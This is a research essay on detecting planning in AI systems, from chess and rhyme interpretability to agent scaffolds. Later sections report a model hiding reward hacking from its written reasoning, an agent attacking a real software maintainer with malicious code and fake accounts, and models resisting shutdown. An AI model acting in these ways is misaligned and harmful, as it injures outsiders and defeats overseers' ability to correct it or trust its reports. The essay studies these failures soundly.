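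Whether "Leela" finds the checkmate therefore depends on whether we mean the policy network or the whole engine, and on how long the engine can search. Many networks run without such a search. Sandmann and colleagues point out that an override in one of these networks would directly affect its behavior, and they cite reports of language models whose middle layers contain a correct answer that later layers replace with a false one from the prompt.

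### What a better mechanistic criterion would require

Someone who treated the policy network as a player trying to win would have wrongly predicted the capture on f1. So would a researcher who had found the look-ahead mechanism and read the winning line from it. The mechanistic criterion did no better here because evidence that look-ahead exists and influences the output does not show that it determines the move.

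Even the strictest of our three grades, a represented plan that causes the actions, is ambiguous in this case. Removing the link in layer 12 changes the probability of the capture, so the represented future move has a causal effect. But the network plays a move other than the capture whether or not the link is there. In other positions, removing the same link does change the move. A better test would measure whether altering the plan changes the action the system takes, not only the probability of an action. The Sokoban interventions did this by counting how often the player followed the edited route. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking also requires that a system's planning drive its behavior.

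The test would also have to measure how often the plan determines the final move. Sandmann and colleagues' figures for the 10,000 puzzles imply that the network solved about 8,860 and failed roughly 450 others that an earlier layer had solved. The final move was therefore correct in about 95 percent of the puzzles that some layer solved. The corresponding figure is about 73 percent for the harder puzzles selected by Jenner and colleagues' rules. These are only rough estimates of how often look-ahead determines the move, since a middle layer can find a move without looking ahead. But they show that the rate depends heavily on which positions we test.

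Caution helps explain why the network overrides winning moves it has found, but it is not enough to predict individual failures. In the set of 10,000 puzzles, 57 percent of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 percent of the solved ones. Combined with the counts above, this means that the network forgot about 10 percent of the solutions that involved a sacrifice and about 3 percent of the others. It still plays the winning move in most positions that require a sacrifice. To predict the exceptions, researchers would need to know how the last layer weighs safety against the line that look-ahead has found, which nobody has yet worked out.

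## Rhyme planning inside language models

A language model writes one token at a time, much as the chess network chooses one move at a time. The second line of a rhyming couplet must make sense and end with a word that rhymes with the last word of the first line. The model could improvise, writing whatever fits and looking for a rhyme at the end, but there may then be no rhyming word that completes the line. Or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it. We can't tell from a good couplet which method the model used, because improvising can, with luck, produce the same line as planning.

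Writing one token at a time doesn't prevent a model from planning. The model keeps the internal activity it computed for earlier tokens, and its attention heads can read that activity when it processes later tokens. If the model selected a rhyme at the line break, that choice could affect every word of the next line.

Researchers divide this kind of planning into two parts. In *forward planning*, the model represents a later word, or a property of it such as its rhyme, and this representation affects what the model writes at that position. In *backward planning*, the representation also affects the words in between, so that they lead up to the planned word. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and this may cause it to write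 "Austin" two words later. But it would probably write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the sentence doesn't require backward planning.

### Rabbit, habit and green

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote the next line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To interpret its activity, they approximated part of its computation with a cross-layer transcoder, which has 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at any time, and many respond to something recognizable, such as a word or a sound.

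When the researchers traced what had led to "rabbit", they found important features at the newline token, which marks the line break. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model wrote any of the second line. The researchers had expected to find improvisation. The "rabbit" features also promoted features that are active before comparisons, which helped produce the word "like".

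When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as the ending. They also injected a "green" feature they had found in another poem. The model ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70 percent of a random sample of 25 poems. For example, after a line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but leads naturally to "green". Injecting "green" while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" affected the final word only when the researchers did it at the newline.

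In these poems, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a plan that caused its output, which meets the strictest of our three grades. It also had two candidate words active at once, like the two routes in the Sokoban network. This suggests search, but the study doesn't establish how the model chose between them.

It is also unclear how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant features. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

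### Three studies of open models

Three related 2026 studies of open-weight models seem to reach conflicting conclusions. *What's the plan?* reports implicit planning in all 23 models tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models planned rhymes forward but did little backward planning. *Where's the Plan?* reports that, of 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters, only Gemma-3-27B relied on rhyme information at the line break.

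The studies intervened in different ways and at different places:

| Study | Change to the model's activity | Where | Test of backward planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What's the plan?* | Added the average difference between lines with two different rhymes | Last word of the first line or newline, whichever worked better | Whether the second line suggests its rhyme when the first line is hidden |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Weakened features for the old rhyme and strengthened features for a new one | End of the first line | Whether the altered line makes the new rhyme more likely than the original line does |
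| *Where's the Plan?* | Replaced it with activity from a poem with a different rhyme | Last word and newline, separately | None |

### The last word and the line break

*What's the plan?* reports that adding its steering pattern at the last word of the first line could change the rhyme in every model tested. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. Steering at the newline had a clear effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

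The results in *Where's the Plan?* are very similar. These are the shares of second lines that switched to the other poem's rhyme when the researchers replaced the activity in all layers at one position:

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The two studies therefore agree about what happens and disagree mainly about what counts as planning. An effect at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning, because a model could show it while improvising, looking back at the first line only when it needs a rhyme. If researchers replaced the activity for "fright" with the activity for "fear", such a model would look back and rhyme with "fear" instead. An effect at the newline is more informative because the newline has no sound of its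 own, so any rhyme information there must have come from earlier tokens.

A rhyme stored at the newline might only be a requirement, such as "rhyme with *fright*", with no particular word chosen. *What's the plan?* tested this by steering models toward either "night" or "light". Steering changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percent in Gemma-2-9B and 50 percent in Gemma-3-27B, less than steering toward a different rhyme did. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku represented particular words, so the evidence from open models supports a less specific kind of plan.

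In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the last word's activity changes the rhyme when done in early layers, but loses most of its effect around layer 30, where replacing the newline's activity starts to change the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* traces this transfer to five attention heads. The researchers first replaced the activity only at the last word and recorded what the five heads passed to the newline. They then ran the original poem and inserted only those recorded signals. This changed the rhyme in 57 percent of lines, compared with 63 percent when they replaced all the newline's activity in the best single layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The five heads therefore carried about 90 percent of the effect, but this share is uncertain because the experiment used only five pairs of poems, and the rates for individual pairs in the best layer ranged from 40 to 90 percent.

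Gemma-3-27B can also rhyme without reading the newline. *What's the plan?* reports that the model still rhymed well, and its lines still led up to their rhymes, when researchers stopped later tokens from reading either the newline or the last word alone. Performance collapsed only when they blocked both. The patching experiment therefore shows that activity at the newline can redirect the rhyme, but not that the model needs this activity to rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* leaves open whether the model ordinarily reads this activity or responds only when researchers alter it.

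In much smaller models, the newline seems to have no influence on the rhyme. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Claude result in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, injecting a word at the newline made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 cases but did not change the rhyme. In a typical result, "Around the beach he soon found out", the injected word was "around" and the line kept its original rhyme.

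The injected features might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also replaced the newline's entire activity with activity from a poem that differed only in the word to be rhymed. The rhyme changed to the other poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because of these results, Jacopin narrowed an earlier claim of replication, made in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026). The results don't refute the finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far larger model. They also fit the other studies, because Jacopin left the last word of the preceding line intact, and small models could still get the rhyme from that word.

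### Whether the words in between lead to the rhyme

*What's the plan?* tests backward planning by hiding the first line of a couplet, removing the last word of the second and asking the model to fill it in. If the model tends to choose a word with the original rhyme, the rest of the second line must point toward that rhyme. All 23 models chose such a word more often than chance. Lines written while a model was steered toward a new rhyme pointed to that rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines pointed to their own.

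Gemma-2-9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When researchers steered it toward words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The steering changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, and a reader could guess "light" from "bathed in a golden".

Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter test. With the first line still visible, they steered Qwen-3 models toward a new rhyme, and the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters produced it about 40 percent of the time. The steering also changed the middle of the line. To test whether this change made the new rhyme more likely, they removed the last word from both the steered line and the original line, then had the model complete each one while still steering it toward the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme in either case, so the changed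 words had not made it easier to reach.

Both studies included Qwen-3 models, so the difference in results probably comes partly from the tests. With the first line hidden, even a slight tendency in the second line can raise the score above chance. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering pushes the model toward the new rhyme whichever line it is completing, so a small contribution from the words is harder to detect. Their rule for finding rhyme features also missed many of them, so some of the old plan may have remained after the edit. The results are compatible if Qwen-3 models do a little backward planning, but not enough to prepare a whole line for its rhyme.

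The traces of the rhyme may also come from the last few words alone. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models usually write most of the line with little planning. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line end cause the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. Occasionally, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active in the 14-billion-parameter model a few tokens early, and the model wrote a phrase that led up to the word, such as "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features in ordinary stories, only about 10 percent of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to it.

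Planning one word ahead is easier to find. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to write "an" before the noun. Hanna and Ameisen found that "accountant" features were already active before the model wrote the article. Removing such features made "an" less likely where it was correct, and strengthening them helped models that would otherwise have written "a". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. Smaller models could often work out the right answer but did not use it in time. In a similar test with numbers, they wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

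*What's the plan?* includes a test that separates planning an answer from the simpler possibility that the verb already written leads the model to that answer. The researchers asked Gemma-3-27B how many keys were left after four of seven were lost. When they steered it toward an answer of one, it wrote "is" instead of "are" in 93 percent of cases and answered "1" in 58 percent. When they supplied "is" themselves without steering, the model never answered "1".

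### Information that a model holds but does not use

Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though writing this sequence requires no planning. Rhyme provides a less artificial example. *Where's the Plan?* trained probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from the activity at the newline. In the largest model of each of the three families, these probes did clearly better than probes on the first token of the second line. But replacing the newline's activity in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever changed the rhyme. An attention head may simply copy the sound of the previous word to the newline, without anything later using that copy.

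Hanna and Ameisen found the same gap in ordinary prose. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. In some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well. They then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had stored its choice there, the animal should have changed to match, but it did so in less than 10 percent of cases for every model tested. The probe may have picked up the topic of the story, which makes some animals more likely than others whether or not the model has chosen one.

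A failed intervention doesn't rule out a plan. The model may store the plan in several places, so changing one copy can leave another to determine the output. Gemma-3-27B, for example, stores the rhyme at both the last word and the newline. A successful intervention is better evidence, especially if it changes the word the model writes. In the chess network, interventions sometimes changed only the probabilities.

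### From a planned word to a planned outcome

A rhyme plan concerns only the model's own text. It is complete once the model writes "rabbit", and the model doesn't have to predict how a reader will respond or what else will happen. Agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense also requires a model of the world. To plan to persuade someone, for example, an AI system would have to represent the person's agreement and choose words because they are likely to produce it.

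Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that might help find such plans. One copy of a model learns to describe internal activity in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed the carrot couplet, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" ahead of time. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the descriptions referred to avoiding detection.

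Avoiding detection is an outcome in the world, since it depends on what somebody else notices. But a description of this kind is only decoded information, and Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong. For example, one description attributed phrases to a text that did not contain them. To show that the model was planning to avoid detection, researchers would have to change the model's internal activity and see whether it stopped concealing its actions.

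Researchers may also have no single word to trace back from. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and looking for the internal activity that contributed to it. This could identify a candidate plan, but researchers would still need to test whether that activity represents an outcome or just a way of speaking.

Suppose a language-model agent has to get a colleague to Lyon by Friday. Researchers might find activity representing Lyon before the agent makes any bookings, and changing it to represent Lille might make the agent book a train and a hotel there. That would be good evidence that the activity affects what the agent does, but a feature for the word "Lyon" could have the same effect, because changing it would put another name into every booking. A better test would be to cancel the train without changing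 the activity. An agent that plans to get the colleague to Lyon should look for another way there, and stop looking if it learns that the colleague has already arrived. If editing the same activity also redirected this new search to Lille, that would be much stronger evidence that the activity represents where the colleague should end up.

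## Written plans in chain-of-thought reasoning and agent scaffolds

An agent that books a colleague's trip to Lyon may also write down its plan. Many language models write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. Many agents run inside a *scaffold*, software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Either can contain a plan in plain words, which a researcher can read without a probe and edit directly.

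A written plan already counts as a represented plan. It is harder to tell whether the plan causes the actions or just accompanies them.

### Generating a plan and acting on one

Carlsmith doesn't count a system as an agentic planner merely because it generates plans. His example is a model like GPT-3, trained to predict text, that receives the prompt "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan:". However good its plan is, the model qualifies only if it writes the plan in order to select outputs, actions or policies that promote its objectives.

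A system can plan without carrying out the plan. Carlsmith allows that a system may qualify even if it can only answer questions, and that planning may concern a single action. Suppose a model advises a bakery to open a second shop because it predicts that the owner will then buy more advice. Giving the advice is the action, and the model chose it for its consequences. Another model might give the same advice only because business plans in its training text usually recommend expansion, and nobody could tell the two models apart by reading the advice.

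Carlsmith also counts a system as planning if it has objectives only once someone gives it a task. An agent that writes a plan at a user's request can therefore qualify if the plan guides what it does.

### Changing one item in a to-do file

Suppose the colleague must be in Lyon by Friday, and the agent writes this file:

1. Book a train that reaches Lyon on Thursday evening.
2. Book a hotel near the station.
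3. Send the itinerary.

We change one item in the file before the agent reads it again. Changing the hotel's location from the station to the river doesn't affect the goal, but changing the day from Thursday to Saturday prevents the agent from achieving it.

| Response | Hotel moved to the river | Arrival moved to Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the change | Books a hotel by the river | Books a train that arrives too late |
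| Ignores the change | Books a hotel near the station | Books the Thursday train and leaves the file as it is |
| Repairs the change | Restores the station and books there | Notices the conflict, corrects the file and books the Thursday train |

The best evidence of agentic planning would be an agent that follows the harmless change to its plan file and repairs the harmful one. The file would then be guiding its actions, and the agent would be checking the file against its objective. An agent that follows both changes may be carrying out the listed steps without regard to their results. If it ignores both, the file may have no effect on its actions.

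An agent could also ignore the file because the original plan is still in its conversation history, so the tester should change every copy of the plan or start a new session in which the agent has only the task and the file. The agent books the Thursday train whether it ignores the change to Saturday or repairs it, so the tester has to look for signs of repair, such as a correction to the file, to distinguish the two.

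Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *From Plan to Action*. They examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing software bugs, with four language models. The standard plan, which came from the scaffold's developers, has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The researchers removed, added or reordered phases, left out the plan, or repeated it every five steps.

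The models differed in how closely they followed the standard plan. Devstral-small usually followed the plan's order but added other actions. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug and adapted its approach to the difficulty of the problem. Without a plan, the models used routines from their training and fixed fewer bugs. A poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan, so the written instructions affected what the agents did.

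Removing a phase from the plan hurt performance even when the agent usually skipped that phase. So a plan can influence an agent that doesn't carry out every item, and counting completed items would miss this influence. Repeating the plan reduced violations and improved results, which suggests that agents sometimes depart from a plan because its influence fades during a long run, rather than because they have found something better.

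### Cutting and corrupting written reasoning

Researchers have applied the same kind of test to the chain of thought. They call reasoning text *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments on Claude models, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. These were the work of Lanham and colleagues in 2023. *LIFT* (2025) gives their measure for cutting the text at step *i*:

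effect = log P(answer | question, all steps) − log P(answer | question, steps before *i*)

If the model gives its answer a probability of 90 percent with the full text and 30 percent with the shortened text, the effect is log 3, or 1.10. If the probability falls only to 88 percent, the effect is 0.02, which means the earlier steps had already determined the answer.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes earlier work on whether models' reasoning text is faithful. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found evidence that it may be unfaithful, especially in larger models. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models often relied on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning.

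*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) treats an unchanged answer after a reasoning step is altered as a sign that the step probably did not causally affect the answer. That inference is risky for models trained to reason at length, because they may notice the alteration and correct it.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this with nine open-weight reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 competition math problems that every model had solved, along with smaller sets of science and logic problems. They cut each model's own reasoning at five points, from 10 to 90 percent of the way through, altered the text and had the model continue eight times. The alterations included random letters, Wikipedia paragraphs, faulty steps and invented facts.

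One problem asks for a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the original number. The answer is 64, because 564 is 12 less than 9 × 64, or 576. The researchers inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. A model can refute this by trying 10, since the claim implies that nine times 10 is 510 − 10, or 500, when it is 90.

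In most conditions, the models got the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations for nearly every problem. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early alterations did more damage than late ones. The alterations also affected what the models wrote next, which suggests that the models were not ignoring their own text. Irrelevant or false material sometimes made the reasoning more than 200 percent longer, and expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check" often preceded a recovery. Paraphrasing preserved the content of the reasoning but removed many of these expressions, and it made the reasoning shorter and less accurate.

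At least some answers therefore stayed the same because the models repaired the alteration. The experiment probably overstates how well the models would recover on harder problems, because it used only problems they had already solved. A late alteration also leaves most of the correct work in place.

Two other studies help distinguish cases where the model corrects an error in its written reasoning from cases where its answer doesn't depend on the erroneous step. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step and deletes everything after it, so the model has no later steps in which to correct the mistake. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts an error such as 3 + 4 = 6, then checks the rest of the reasoning and the final answer separately. If the written reasoning kept the error but the answer was right,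 the model would have corrected it outside the text.

### Reasoning that a model needs

A model may need its reasoning text to work out an answer, or it may already have the answer and write an explanation to go with it. Suppose a model multiplies 347 by 286 by writing three partial products, 2,082, 27,760 and 69,400, and adding them to get 99,242. If we change the first to 2,182 and the model uses the text to calculate, its answer should rise by exactly 100. If it still answers 99,242 without remarking on the change, it must have got the answer some other way. A rise of exactly 100 is better evidence that the model uses the text than just any change in the answer, because any disturbance might confuse the model.

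*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes text that determines the answer from text that is necessary for it. An explanation written after the fact can match the answer perfectly even if the model answered directly from the prompt. The paper notes that reading the text cannot establish necessity, because the test is whether changing the text changes the answer.

According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, two studies from 2025 found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. The paper also cites 2026 work showing that reasoning can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. One chain of thought can therefore contain both necessary and performative steps. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) notes that tests of a whole chain can show whether the answer depends on it, but not how much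 the answer depends on each step.

An agent coordinating 12 bookings with different deadlines may need a written schedule to keep track of them. An agent with one obvious booking to make might write a plan only because its instructions ask for one. Changing the written plan should therefore affect the first agent's actions much more reliably than the second's.

### Training on written reasoning

Even text that a model needs can omit part of what guides its behavior. Google analyzed a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, to estimate how that pressure affects *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its training reward without properly doing the task.

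Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning and did not contribute to any released model. During the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 percent less frequent. But features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more frequent, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the decline in mentions.

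For a rough calculation from these figures, suppose a sample from the start of training contained 1,000 hacks, and the number rose by 26 percent, as the associated features did. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from 112 to about 459, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Hacking-related terms fell by more than that, which suggests that the model also became less explicit about many of the hacks it still mentioned.

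Somebody who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was hacking less. The run shows that the model could hack without mentioning it, so finding no plan in the text is weak evidence that there is no plan. The run doesn't show that the model planned to conceal anything, because if training discouraged talk of hacking, the model could have learned to leave it out as a habit.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that penalizing models for drifting too far from their original outputs led to a mismatch between their reasoning and their behavior. The models learned to exploit the reward, but their reasoning described really solving the problem. This may be because the penalty preserved the original model's way of writing about problems while the reward changed what the model did.

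### One agent measured from outside and inside

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues studied both the behavior and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a small grid with walls and had to reach a goal square, reasoning before each move.

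The agent chose an optimal move 97.3 percent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7 percent on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. We would expect this if the agent was responding to the task itself and not to familiar layouts.

The key-and-door tests described earlier had more mixed results. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75 percent went toward the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of these runs, compared with 75.5 percent on the same grids without a key.

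"It wants to reach the goal" is therefore a good but incomplete description of the agent's behavior. An observer who saw only the runs with a door would not have known about its attraction to keys, because fetching the key was also the right thing to do there.

The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The probes identified about 70 percent of squares correctly and tended to place the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. On average, 57.9 percent of the agent's mistakes would have been optimal moves on the reconstructed grid. Some of these matches may be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves, but they suggest that the agent often pursued the goal using a faulty map. Someone observing only the agent's behavior could not have told whether it had a faulty map or was not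 pursuing the goal.

Another probe tried to read the agent's next ten moves. It had to predict all of them at once, so that it could not build a plausible route from its own earlier guesses. Arghal and colleagues compared the model's activity before and after it reasoned about its first move:

| Moves predicted correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
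| First five moves | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

After the model reasoned, the probe was better at predicting the next move but worse at predicting sequences of five or more. The accuracy of the reconstructed map also fell from about 75 to 60 percent. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the wider surroundings toward the choice of the next action. The model may also have less need to keep a longer plan in its activity if it has just written one, because it can reread the text.

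The probe's results are weak evidence that a plan is represented. It got five moves right in only about one case in 14, and random guessing is an easy standard to beat because routes often continue in a straight line. There is even less evidence that the plan causes the moves. When the researchers swapped in activity from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere, the agent's choices changed only if the swap was made in all layers at once, at the tokens for the grid or the token just before the move. Swapping activity in a single layer, at the kind of tokens where the probes had worked, had no effect.

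The written reasoning did not always contain a longer plan either. In separate trials that hid parts of the grid, the model wrote almost only about its next step and rarely considered its earlier moves. It often walked back and forth or headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable model, had the same problems.

### Scaffolds that search

A scaffold can run a search that the model does not run by itself. Suppose a program prompts a language model for three ways to get the colleague to Lyon and then, in separate requests, for the probability that each one will get her there by Friday. The model outputs 95 percent for the train, 85 percent for a flight and 60 percent for a night bus. The program picks the option with the highest probability and calls a booking tool to buy the train ticket.

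This meets our definition of search. But the program has no information about trains, and the model never compares the three options. If we swapped the first two numbers before the program read them, it would book the flight. The numbers cause the choice through the program's code, so we can say that the whole system plans without saying that the model does.

Carlsmith explicitly accepts that many interacting systems can together meet his definition of an agentic planner, even if none of them plans agentically on its own. He counts AlphaGo and AlphaZero as planners, and both combine neural networks with a search algorithm that engineers wrote. He adds that all complex cognition consists of many simpler steps, so finding simple rules or habits among the parts does not settle whether the whole system plans.

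The model could also do the same work in one chain of thought, listing the three options, estimating their chances and choosing the train without an outside program to compare them. We could test whether the written comparison drives the choice by swapping the estimates for the train and the flight and letting the model continue. If it chose the flight, it would be using the text as working memory for a search. If it still chose the train, it might have noticed that the estimates were wrong, or it might have decided before writing the list.

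In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model and its growing text together carry out the search. The model compares options over several hundred tokens, though the computation for any single token may not contain a comparison. Researchers who look for plans held only in a model's activations are therefore studying a smaller system than those who edit its written reasoning.

Other parts of a scaffold can affect whether a plan controls the actions. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses a verifier to check whether an agent's actions preserve the structure of its declared plan. It also considers a simpler design without an explicit plan, where the model chooses each action from the latest feedback. The paper notes that an agent may succeed at a task through memorization or chance, so success doesn't show whether it followed a plan. A scaffold that also rejected any action departing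 from the declared plan would make the plan control the system's behavior, even if the model tended to ignore it.

Whether we should judge the model or the whole agent depends on what we want to predict. To predict what an AI travel agent will book, we should test the model, program, files and tools together, because testing the model alone would miss the program's search. To predict what the model will do in another company's scaffold, we need to know which of the agent's abilities don't depend on the current scaffold. A tester could remove the search and keep the model, then restore the search and substitute another model. If the agent could find alternatives to a canceled train with either model, but only when it had the search, its ability to replan would come mainly from the scaffold.

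## Inferring goals from the conduct of frontier AI agents

An AI agent that books the wrong train may have misread the date or may be pursuing something other than the trip it was given. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, had to investigate a more serious version of this problem after a test in July 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

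In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

"It wants the protected data and will use any route to get it" describes this behavior well. But the model had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have taken them for characters in the exercise. If so, it misunderstood its situation and might have respected the limits of the exercise had it known where they were. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, in August, AISI could not yet tell when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world.

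### Replaying the attack with more information

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident. A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue while another AI model made up realistic responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 direct questions about the maintainer.

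They first replaced misleading words such as "personas", then added up to 16 clarifications. One stated that the attack would have consequences for real people, and another that the maintainer was not an authorized target. A third stated that nothing in the exercise used the project's software, so the attack could not lead to the data. They ran 25 replays with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16.

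If the model had attacked only because it lacked this information, the clarifications should have reduced the attacks. The attack rate did not change, and with all 16 clarifications the model attacked in all 25 replays, though the true rate could still be as low as about 89 percent. Preparing an attack also counted as attacking. The model's answers to questions did change, and after about four clarifications it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

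The unchanged rate rules out the explanation that the model would have stopped if somebody had told it the facts. It doesn't rule out a false belief, because the model could have read the facts and dismissed them. When the researchers questioned it after every turn of the replays with all 16 clarifications, it said more and more often that the maintainer was part of the simulation and that attacking would help with the task. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this increase. Another AI model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed in these 25 replays and judged that it counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays and for a link in only one.

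Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was not. Mythos 5 most often cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, which is just as likely if the maintainer is a human programmer. It also argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the attack must be the intended solution, which assumes what it was trying to prove. Less capable Anthropic models used fewer invalid arguments, so lack of ability is probably not the cause. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they had no detailed information about the training.

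A further condition kept the 16 clarifications and added a section telling the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done to the maintainer. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12 percent). This is troubling, but the large drop is evidence that the model was neither running a fixed routine nor trying to harm the maintainer as an end in itself. It responded much more to a prohibition than to facts about who would get hurt. We would expect this from a system that pursues its task by any means its instructions seem to allow.

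Telling Mythos 5 that the attack could not lead to the data resembles the causal tests described earlier, which change what an action leads to. A system that attacks only to get the data should stop once it learns that the attack can't get it. Mythos 5 continued, but its answers suggest that it had not accepted the correction, so the result doesn't show that it was indifferent to consequences.

The model may instead have just been working through its own list. The edited summaries still listed the attack as a next step, and an agent may carry out a plan file's items without regard to their results. A larger experiment makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated scenarios that began with a summary of failed attempts at a cybersecurity exercise, and measured how far models went toward attacking an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious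 code in 60 percent of runs.

### Models that resisted shutdown

Instructions were also central to a dispute that began in 2025, when the AI safety organization Palisade Research reported that some models resisted being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the experiment, in which thirteen models solved math problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

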